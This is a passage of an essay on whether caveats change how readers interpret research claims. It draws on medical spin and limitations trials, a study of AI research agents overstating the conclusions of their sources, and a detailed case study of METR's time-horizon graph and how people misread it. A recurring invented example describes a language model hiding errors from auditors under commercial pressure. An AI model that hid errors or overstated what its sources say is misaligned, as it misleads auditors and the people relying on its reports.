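All ten of those models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest recent test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), covers a harder task, in which AI systems search for sources and write a long report with citations.

The researchers took the main conclusions from each report and had one AI agent search the cited sources for supporting evidence. A second agent looked for anything that limited or contradicted each conclusion. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or 5 as severe. The results for the largest of their four question sets were as follows.

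| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open system) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open system) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Even the best systems overstated more than a quarter of their main conclusions. At least some of the questions were about AI research, which makes this evidence more relevant than evidence from medical summaries. For example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images looked more promising than another. One of its sources, a paper on a model of the favoured type, showed that model performing worse than its rival on one benchmark.

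The Claude models did best in 2025 and were behind the GPT systems here, but the tasks differ too much to say the order has changed. There is also no human comparison, and experts writing a review of the same sources might overstate some conclusions too.

One possible cause is that the systems do not read what they cite. GPT 5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and a system that relies on search previews is unlikely to see a limitations section. The researchers found that reading the full documents can reduce the problem. But Luna had one of the lowest rates of the problem despite opening so few pages, so whether a system reads its sources explains only part of the difference between systems.

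### How people and models read general statements

Broad wording does less harm if readers automatically narrow it. A specialist who reads "language models hide errors" may take it to mean "some models did, in this experiment". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this with findings from psychology and medicine. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

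Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers randomly varied across participants whether each conclusion appeared as a general statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

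Across all groups, raters judged general statements to apply more widely than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) and the hedged ones (by 0.30). Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the general statements 0.32 points narrower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. ChatGPT-5 also rated them one point more credible than laypeople did.

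Specialist knowledge seems to matter more than education in general. People with graduate degrees in other subjects did not differ significantly from laypeople, though these groups were small. A legislator with a law degree may therefore read a general claim about AI much as a layperson would. This is an extrapolation, because the study included no claims about AI and no separate group of AI researchers.

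The results also suggest that putting conclusions in the past tense would be an easy way to improve abstracts. Participants found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than general ones, while hedging made conclusions less credible. The bookkeeping paper's abstract could read that the model "left the error out of 38 reports" rather than that language models "hide errors", and it would probably be no less convincing. But the change of tense narrowed laypeople's reading by about half a point less than psychologists', and it affected the two models even less.

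## Experiments that show readers the limitations

A limitations section doesn't change the claim itself, as putting a conclusion in the past tense does. It adds a warning elsewhere, so it works only if readers combine the warning with the claim. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people the same summary with and without the warning. The experiments below used findings from medicine, psychology and public policy; none used an AI safety claim.

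### Twenty-seven words in a medical abstract

*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) describes the most direct test. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. Every abstract favoured the treatment under review. The researchers made two versions of each, one without any mention of limitations and one with a short passage on limitations just before the conclusion.

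The researchers based the passages on weaknesses in the full articles and kept each to two sentences, with a median length of 27 words. The passage for a review of two cancer treatments mentioned that samples were small, methods were weak, none of the trials was blinded, and two had closed early.

Three hundred clinicians each read one abstract, half with the passage and half without. They then answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

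| Question | Without limitations | With limitations | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the results | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the conclusion is valid | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
| Confidence that the treatment could benefit patients | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the results could influence their practice | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.08 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
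| Rigour of the review | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

A positive difference means that the passage lowered the rating. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The first row shows the main result. Yavchitz and colleagues planned the trial to detect a one-point fall in confidence, and the interval excludes a fall that large. It does not exclude a half-point fall, about a tenth of the starting score. So the passage had at most a small effect on these readers.

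The clinicians also had little room to lose confidence, because their average rating was below the midpoint even without the passage. All of them had been corresponding authors on reports of clinical trials, and 53% had written at least one systematic review, so they would have known that reviews often rest on small or unblinded trials. In the cancer example, both versions gave the size of the review as four trials and 286 patients, and an expert could see that the samples were small without being told. Readers who have already allowed for a weakness are right not to change their rating when someone points it out.

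The 300 participants were also a small minority of the 4,807 people the researchers emailed. Of the 394 who logged on, the researchers excluded 89 who were not clinicians and five who did not finish. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but people who volunteer to assess an abstract may not read it the way a doctor would between appointments.

The groups differed by chance in a way that the researchers do not discuss. Of the clinicians who read abstracts without the passage, 67% had training in clinical epidemiology, compared with 51% of those who read abstracts with it. If this training makes people more sceptical, it would have lowered confidence in the group without the passage and hidden part of any effect the passage had.

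The caveats in this experiment were much easier to notice than those in an AI safety paper would be, because they were in the abstract, whereas a limitations section at ACL comes after the conclusion. But they were also mild, and probably few were as damaging as the second run in the invented bookkeeping study, where the number of hidden errors fell from 38 to 3.

### Policy summaries for laypeople and civil servants

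Yavchitz and colleagues called for trials with less expert readers. *Effect of Emphasizing Methodological Limitations of Primary Studies* (Beaulieu-Guay, Béchard and colleagues, 2026) has since reported two randomised experiments whose readers included laypeople and civil servants. These readers are much closer to the people who act on AI safety claims. The experiments used the format of the plain-language summaries published by the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews evidence on social policy.

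When a summary emphasised the limitations of the underlying studies, readers rated the studies' methods lower, but they did not see the findings as less definitive or change their attitudes to the policy. Removing the images made little difference to how they interpreted the limitations.

This result is more worrying than the one from the clinicians, because these readers had clearly noticed the caveats. They thought less of the studies but believed the conclusion just as strongly. A legislator who read the bookkeeping paper in the same way would agree that one model is weak evidence about "language models" but still support a ban on AI in accounting.

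An earlier trial, by a team that included two of the same researchers, suggests why this might happen. In *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance*, Béchard, Kimmerle and colleagues (2022) gave 259 American and Canadian graduates a summary of research on laws that make cyclists wear helmets. About half saw a version with a paragraph near the top, marked with a logo, on the studies' limitations. The researchers also varied the findings, so some summaries reported that the laws increased helmet use and others reported no evidence that they did.

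On seven-point scales, the limitations paragraph made the findings seem 0.22 points more tentative (interval −0.11 to 0.55) and raised support for the laws by 0.24 points (interval −0.10 to 0.57). Neither effect was statistically significant. By comparison, reporting that the laws worked raised support by 0.79 points.

Few readers seem to have relied on the paragraph. The researchers asked which part of the summary had helped most in answering the questions. Of the 128 people who had seen the paragraph, 15 chose it and 45 chose the key messages.

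The result for support is also hard to interpret because sensible readers would move in opposite directions depending on what the studies found, and the average would hide this. Weaknesses in the studies are a reason to doubt helmet laws if the studies found that the laws work, but a reason to keep an open mind about them if the studies found no effect. Béchard and colleagues estimated that the paragraph's effect on support was 0.23 points lower when the findings favoured the laws, as one would expect from sensible readers. But the interval for this difference ran from −0.90 to 0.44, so the trial was too small to settle whether the effect depended on the findings.

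Experiments on AI safety would face the same problem. A caveat to "This model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent" should make readers more worried, while a caveat to "Language models hide errors from auditors" should make them less worried. A study that mixed both kinds of claim and asked readers how dangerous AI is might find no average effect, even if every reader had adjusted correctly.

### Rewriting the conclusion

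The effect on readers is clearer when researchers change the main message. Much of the evidence comes from work on spin, reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data justify. Spin is common in medical papers, but only one of the 35 reports reviewed in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) was a randomised trial of how it affects readers.

That trial was *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). Its corresponding author, Isabelle Boutron, also worked on the limitations trial with Yavchitz, and the two designs are very similar. Again, 300 clinicians each read one abstract and gave ratings from 0 to 10. The original abstracts described cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, but their conclusions contained spin. Half the clinicians read an original and half read a version rewritten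 without the spin.

Clinicians who read the original abstracts, which contained spin, rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who read versions without it (interval 0.07 to 1.35). *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, in The ASCO Post, gives average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. These readers were at least as sceptical as those in the limitations trial, but the wording still affected their ratings.

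Spin also led them to rate the trials as less rigorous, at 4.5 with spin against 5.1 without, even though it made them think better of the treatment. Beaulieu-Guay and colleagues similarly found that readers lowered their opinion of the methods but did not change their opinion of the findings.

The two trials do not establish that clinicians are swayed by spin but not by limitations. On the question about benefit to patients, the limitations passage lowered ratings by about 0.1 points and removing spin lowered them by about 0.7. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between these effects at 0.6 points, give or take 0.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

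Readers may also resist an overstated conclusion if the abstract includes the main result. In a later trial with Japanese primary care doctors, researchers added the main result to any abstract that had left it out. The doctors rated the treatment about equally beneficial whether or not the conclusion overstated the benefit. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, describe these doctors as making a sound judgement despite the overstatement. This is a reason to put both of the bookkeeping paper's numbers in the abstract, where readers can compare them with the claim.

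The largest effects come from news stories. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 people, nearly all patients or carers, from an online health community. Each read one story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin. The rewritten versions lowered ratings of the drug's likely benefit by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without random assignment and 2.3 for later randomised trials.

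The researchers changed every headline and removed exaggerated language at the same time as they added cautions, so these effects can't be credited to the cautions alone. The trials support rewriting a whole misleading story, but they cannot show how much would change if a journalist kept the headline and added a caution at the end.

The cautions seem to have influenced readers less than they could have. The standard caution for laboratory and animal studies was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. People who read the rewritten stories about such studies still rated the drug's probability of benefiting patients at 5.8 out of 10 on average. The scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so 5.8 does not mean 58%, but it is much higher than the caution implied.

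### What a caveat tells people about the researchers

A caveat can also make researchers seem less confident in their findings. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people short news stories adapted from health press releases and asked how confident the researchers were. A general caveat about the need for more research lowered the rating by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and a caveat that also gave a specific reason lowered it by 19.

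Another experiment used "caveats" that placed no limit on the finding. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, with the caveat that testosterone also increased activity in a brain region whose function is under debate. Such caveats still lowered perceived confidence by six points, but the same material had no such effect when the researchers introduced it as an exciting development. Readers were apparently responding in part to words such as "one caveat", regardless of what followed.

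Bott and colleagues did not ask whether readers themselves believed the findings. A reader can recognise that a scientist is being careful and still accept the claim completely, perhaps more readily because of that care. Each participant also read several stories, some with caveats and some without, which probably made the caveats stand out. The clinicians in the limitations trial saw only one abstract, so they had nothing to compare it with.

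In the experiments, caveats did not make news stories less interesting or harder to understand, which removes one excuse for leaving them out. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were about as likely to choose press releases with strong caveats as those without. The researchers acknowledge that professional editors may be less forgiving. If the result holds for technology reporting, a press officer at an AI company could mention that a finding comes from one model without losing coverage.

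Careful wording can even make a study look better than it is. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, tested this on 142 people, mostly psychology researchers and doctoral students. Each read two abstracts of fictional studies that tracked children without running an experiment. In one abstract, early skills "caused" later success at school, and in the other they only "predicted" it, which is more cautious because the children could have differed in other ways. Both abstracts ended by recommending better early teaching, which makes sense only if the skills do cause the success.

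Participants rated the quality of the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.53 points higher on a five-point scale when the abstract used the cautious wording, although the methods were the same. They also rated support for the recommendation 0.16 to 0.25 points higher with the cautious wording, but this effect was clearly above zero only in the full sample.

Over half the participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the difference in wording, often because they thought both abstracts made causal claims. If many psychologists already read "predicts" as causal, using it instead of "causes" will not protect readers much. The effect on quality was similar, and if anything larger, among the 55 people who passed this check and met the study's other criteria.

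An AI safety paper could fall into the same pattern if it described hidden errors as "associated with" commercial pressure, then recommended that regulators restrict AI in auditing. Reviewers who dislike overclaiming would approve of the wording and might look less closely at the recommendation. This extrapolates from psychologists reading about schools, but machine-learning reviewers also follow instructions to watch for overbroad claims.

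### Readers who discount everything already

One explanation for the weak effects is that readers already discount the findings before they see the caveat. This fits the limitations trial, where the clinicians' confidence was low from the start. It also fits the helmet experiment, where people who said helmet laws fell within their professional expertise rated the findings one point more tentative than other participants did.

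In Tsujimoto and colleagues' study, 67% of doctors who had led clinical research scored an overstated conclusion below 5 for validity, and 50% scored a fair conclusion that low. Among the other doctors, the figures were 49% and 40%. The experienced researchers were harsher on both kinds of conclusion, even the fair ones, but their scepticism did not stop them from distinguishing between the two.

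Doctors also respond when a study's methods are visibly weak. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues in which 269 specialists in internal medicine read abstracts of invented drug trials. The researchers varied the trials' rigour by changing features such as random assignment, sample size and the number of patients who dropped out. NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them.

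Expert readers can therefore adjust for weaknesses, at least when the description of the methods includes several large ones. A one-sentence warning that a review has the usual problems may add too little to change their judgment.

This explanation cannot apply to laypeople, who don't have this habit. It would apply to AI safety claims mainly when the readers are other machine-learning researchers, who may mentally add "in these models, with these prompts" to any general statement. Peters and colleagues found that specialists in psychology and biomedicine read general claims more narrowly than laypeople do, which is consistent with this.

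### Readers who treat caveats as routine

Readers may also ignore caveats because every paper has them. The passages in the limitations trial mostly described problems that affect many medical reviews, such as publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. A reader who has seen that warning many times has little reason to think it is especially relevant to the review they are reading.

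Caveats may have worked so well on Bott and colleagues' readers because they are rare in health news. Bott and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 14% of British press releases, and 18% of the resulting news stories, included a suitable warning about cause and effect. A caveat in a news story is unusual enough to suggest that the scientists are worried about something.

At the ACL conferences, more than 99% of papers now have a limitations section, so readers can't judge a paper by whether it has one. If readers respond mainly to authors admitting a weakness, the mandate may have reduced that effect by requiring every author to admit one. Readers would then have to rely on the section's content to tell a fragile finding from a solid one. This is speculation, because none of these experiments varied how common caveats were.

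Experiments on funding statements, another routine disclosure, gave mixed results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found that naming the funder or the authors' financial interests did not significantly change confidence in the conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* also found no effect of funding statements on Dutch psychiatrists. In Kesselheim's experiment, doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, but they knew the study was about funding. People may use a routine disclosure only when something directs their attention to it.

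### Readers who cannot turn a caveat into a smaller belief

The best-supported explanation, at least for non-specialists, is that readers understand the caveat but do not know how it should change their view of the findings. This fits the readers who lowered their opinion of the methods but not of the findings. "The studies had no control group" is easy to understand as a criticism, but working out how much less to believe the result takes knowledge that most people don't have.

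It can be hard for readers to know how a study's limitations should change their opinion. In the helmet experiment, they read that researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect, which would make the laws look better than they are. They also read that some of the analyses could mask temporary effects, which might make the laws look worse. They were not told which problem was larger, or whether either was big enough to matter, so it was reasonable for them to leave their opinion unchanged.

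Some readers dismiss a finding when they are told its limitations. In *A very first clue on the subject*, a focus-group study of plain-language summaries of psychology research, one lay participant read that more studies were needed and concluded, "I can't rely on that at all". Others appreciated the openness and thought it made the text more scientific. Participants also wanted an overall rating of how reliable the results were, which would have saved them from having to judge this from the limitations themselves.

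The limitations trial shows little sign that caveats made some readers more trusting and others less, two reactions that could cancel out in an average. Opposite reactions would normally spread the ratings out, but confidence ratings varied slightly less with the passage than without it (a standard deviation of 2.3 against 2.5). This is only a crude check, and laypeople may react differently from clinicians.

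Authors who follow Ross and Zaidi's recipe do some of this work for the reader, as the bookkeeping authors would by giving both numbers.

*The risk of normative bias in reporting empirical research*, which discusses studies of prenatal screening, proposes that authors also state serious limitations in the abstract, and perhaps in the title. The trial by Yavchitz and colleagues suggests that moving a mild, general caveat into the abstract would do little for expert readers. A caveat in the title is more promising because it usually changes the claim itself, so readers have less to correct for.

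### Testing readers on an AI safety claim

All these experiments measured whether ratings moved, but none could determine how far they should have moved. When a clinician's confidence stays at 4.5, the caveat may have failed, or the clinician may have already judged the review correctly. A study of AI safety claims could avoid this problem.

Researchers could use the bookkeeping study to test whether readers adjust correctly, because the right answer is known. They could randomly give readers one of four abstracts: one with no caveat, one with the vague caveat about wording, one with both numbers, or one with the claim itself rewritten to mention commercial pressure. They could then ask how many errors in 100 the same model would hide if nobody mentioned losing a client. Readers who answer 38 have not adjusted, and those who answer about 3 have adjusted correctly. Researchers could also ask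 how many errors the model would hide under commercial pressure, to identify readers who had dismissed the whole study, since the correct answer there is still 38.

The readers should include legislative staff, journalists and managers as well as machine-learning researchers, since expertise seems to matter so much in medicine. Researchers should also repeat the questions a week or two later, because Bott and colleagues point out that people tend to remember the gist and forget the details. A reader who adjusts their view after seeing the limitations may remember only "AI hides errors" by the time of a committee meeting.

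Such an experiment would still not test whether readers find the caveat, which they must do before they can adjust for it. The studies above put the caveat in a short text and asked people to read it. To learn how many readers reach a limitations section on their own, researchers would have to give them whole papers and record which pages they open and for how long. The Japanese doctors took a median of 162 seconds to read and rate a single abstract, and someone who spent that long on a conference paper would be unlikely to reach a limitations section after the conclusion.

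## METR's time-horizon graph

The experiments on readers used short texts about medicine, psychology and policy, but METR's time-horizon graph is an example from AI safety. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its graph plots the time people need for the software tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates, and the trend is exponential. The abstract of the paper that presents the graph includes several caveats, but many people still misread the finding.

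Few AI safety claims have reached as wide an audience as METR's time-horizon graph. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that The New York Times compared the graph to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer chips' power. They add that the graph helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

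### How the measure works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. If those tasks take people two hours, the horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes them in ten minutes.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second (such as picking out a certain type of file from a list) and the longest 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve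 to its results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model succeeds half the time when t equals h. With logarithms to base 2 and an invented β of 0.6, a model with a 110-minute horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at 22-minute tasks and 23% of attempts at tasks lasting a little over seven hours.

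Success near the horizon varies by task, so a model doesn't have an even chance on each one. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

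The main claim is about the trend, which Kwa and colleagues estimate as a doubling of horizons every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. They predicted that if the trend continued and held for real software work, AI would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

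### Where the authors put the caveats

The table follows the revised version of the paper, which includes o3.

| Caveat | Abstract | Main text | Limitations paragraph and appendix on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results may not carry over to other work | Forecast opens with "If these results generalize" | A section of checks; a footnote confines the forecast to software | Horizons depend on the field and the choice of tasks |
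| Test tasks are tidier than real ones | Not stated | Models do much worse on "messier" tasks | Five differences, including automatic scoring and few tasks where one mistake is costly |
| Succeeding half the time is not reliability | 50% is part of the definition | At 80% success, horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter | Success rates near 100% are hard to measure |
| Human times depend on the people | Mentions only that they had relevant expertise | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to fix problems in METR's code | Horizons depend on people's skill and knowledge of the project |
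| Each model's figure is imprecise | "Around 110 minutes" | Error bars are wide; the authors trust the slope more | Longer horizons are harder to measure |
| The trend may change | Says only that it may have sped up | Gives reasons it could speed up or slow down | Not stated |

This is much better disclosure than most of the abstracts in *Frontier Lag* offered. Someone who reads only the abstract learns that the tasks involved software, that success means completing them half the time, and that the forecast depends on a condition. But they have to work out from the definition that the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.

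The paper's "Limitations and future work" paragraph is one of the less informative places to read about its limitations. It has about 90 words, fewer than the typical limitations section at ACL, and much of it refers readers to appendices. Anyone who judged the paper by that paragraph would badly underrate its candour.

METR's own publicity left out two of the paper's main caveats, so the omission did not begin with journalists. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique in the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes the summary on METR's website. The summary describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate. It also predicts that in under a decade AI agents will independently complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks, but leaves out the abstract's condition that the results generalise.

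METR was not required to include these caveats. It released the paper as a preprint, outside any conference, and that version made the graph famous. The authors may have prepared the revision for NeurIPS, since it ends with a section headed "Acknowledgments and Disclosure of Funding", the heading in that conference's template. NeurIPS would have required the checklist but not a limitations section. The revision also narrows the title, which was *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, by adding the word "Software", so everyone who cites the new title repeats one of the caveats.

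### How people read the graph

Some strong readings appeared within days. Todd wrote in *The most important graph in AI right now* that the trend "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work). Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon on software tasks was mid-2029, though they thought it could come in 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. They wrote in a footnote that this would not be the same as general AI, but that such a system might still be very capable in general.

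Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) asked why AI had not automated more of the economy if it could do most hour-long tasks, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. It was a good question, but METR's paper had shown only that the best model completed about half of the self-contained software tasks of that length.

Later accounts often confused the time a human needs for a task with the time an AI spends on it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that METR's data "projects week-long autonomous tasks by late 2026", which most people would take to mean an AI working alone for a week. Even Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which mentions that people often misinterpret the graph, says the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The paper's figure was seven months, though more recent models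 have improved faster.

By early 2026, METR's staff were publicly correcting misreadings of the graph. Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's authors, told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review in February that "people are reading too much into the graph". Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, repeated the remark and argued that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. The first myth Thompson listed was that the graph measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

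The way the graph spread probably helped cause this. Witkin describes people repeatedly posting screenshots of it on X. A screenshot shows the line and the axis labels but not the abstract, so a caveat in the abstract would have reached only people who looked up the paper.

Prominent disclosure did not prevent people from misreading the graph. It may have made misreadings less common or less extreme, but there is no way to tell from this case because METR never released the graph without it. Nobody seems to have counted the misreadings either. The evidence comes from METR's staff, journalists and individual articles, and nobody had a reason to write about people who understood the graph correctly.

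### What the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 means

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, still defended its main results but thought many people overstated the precision of those results and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR had estimated at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

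METR computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the horizon thousands of times on random redraws of the tasks and runs. The interval is wide because the test had few long tasks and the models were beginning to exceed the range it could measure. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the paper's rate. The interval includes both two hours and two and a half working days. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

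Even the lower end of the interval is 27 times GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, so the figure is still meaningful. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's estimate. For example, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes lies inside the interval for Opus 4.5, but this does not mean that the two models were probably equal.

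Other misreadings conflict with the definition of a time horizon and would be wrong even if the confidence interval were narrow. Opus 4.5's figure of nearly five hours does not mean that it could work unattended for that long, because the hours measure how long the tasks take humans, and models usually finish much sooner. The figure also does not mean that a company could hand over any shorter task. Kwa points out that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

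The figure is also a poor guide to other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. If Opus 4.5 fell within that range, its horizon for such tasks would be about three to seven minutes.

Kwa stands by the trend's slope and the forecast of a one-month horizon in about 2030, and considers both more important than any single model's figure. News coverage tends to favour the single figures because there is a new one for each model.

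### Weaknesses that looked like methods

Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. Some of the criticism repeats METR's own caveats, which Witkin credits METR for stating. For example, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reported these lower scores, but also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

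The more serious charge is that METR was less open about the people it timed. HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, had only about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded them for working slowly. About a third of the HCAST tasks had public solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

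METR disclosed most of these facts in its HCAST paper when it described its methods. But according to Witkin, the paper's section on problems with interpreting the human results does not mention the recruitment or the pay. In terms of Ross and Zaidi's recipe, METR said where the limitation arose but did not explain how it could affect the results. Few readers would spot the problem from a description of how METR hired people.

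It is also unclear whether the errors make models look better or worse than they are. Witkin is almost certain that the human times are too long, which would make models look better, and METR agrees that the times probably overestimate how long experts would take on familiar projects. But Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful attempts, which they say makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do.

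A common defence is that errors in the human times would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, where knowing the project saves more time. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, or about once every six months. If the human times for long tasks were five times too long and those for short tasks were right, o3's horizon would be 22 minutes and the doubling time would be about eight months. If the long-task times were 18 times too long, the highest ratio METR found between contractors and its own engineers, the doubling time would be about ten months. Growth would still be exponential, but the forecast dates would be years later.

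In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several of these worries on METR's data. METR's published intervals treat the human times as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. These results support Kwa's view of the trend and Witkin's view of the individual figures, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

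Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. A rise in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although the graph's scale makes every tenfold increase look equal. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend.

Transformer reports that METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments by the time of publication. Kwa's note discusses some of the same issues, including the skill of the people timed and the failed attempts, but does not mention Witkin.

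### The graph in late 2026

METR has since moved some caveats closer to the graph. The results page, which went live in February 2026, has questions and answers below the graph. METR answers "No" to the first question, which is whether "time horizon" means how long AI agents can act autonomously.

METR also enlarged the test. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it needed longer ones. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. This eased the shortage of long tasks but worsened another weakness, the reliance on estimated task lengths, because long tasks are expensive to time. In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had an estimated length instead of a measured one. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the share in the new version is 29%.

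In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert. Thompson's article came out two weeks later and still gave the February figure of more than 14 hours. The change was far smaller than the uncertainty Kwa had described, so it would have made little difference to readers who had taken the error bars seriously.

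When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned beside the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At least two later accounts reflected this warning. Metavert mentions that the model was at the upper end of what the test can measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, leaves out models above 16 hours and states that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. It still extends the trend to tasks that take people a year, but describes the result as an extrapolation. Two examples cannot show that a notice beside a graph works better than a caveat in an abstract, though the notice is at least harder to miss.

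On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so this time the title includes a caveat. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that software can check, progress remained exponential.

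The update addresses two of the original caveats, the shortage of long tasks and the reliance on automatic scoring, and the results suggest that the second mattered. METR's earlier follow-up work had also suggested this, because models' success rates dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR addressed a third caveat by studying other fields, where it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

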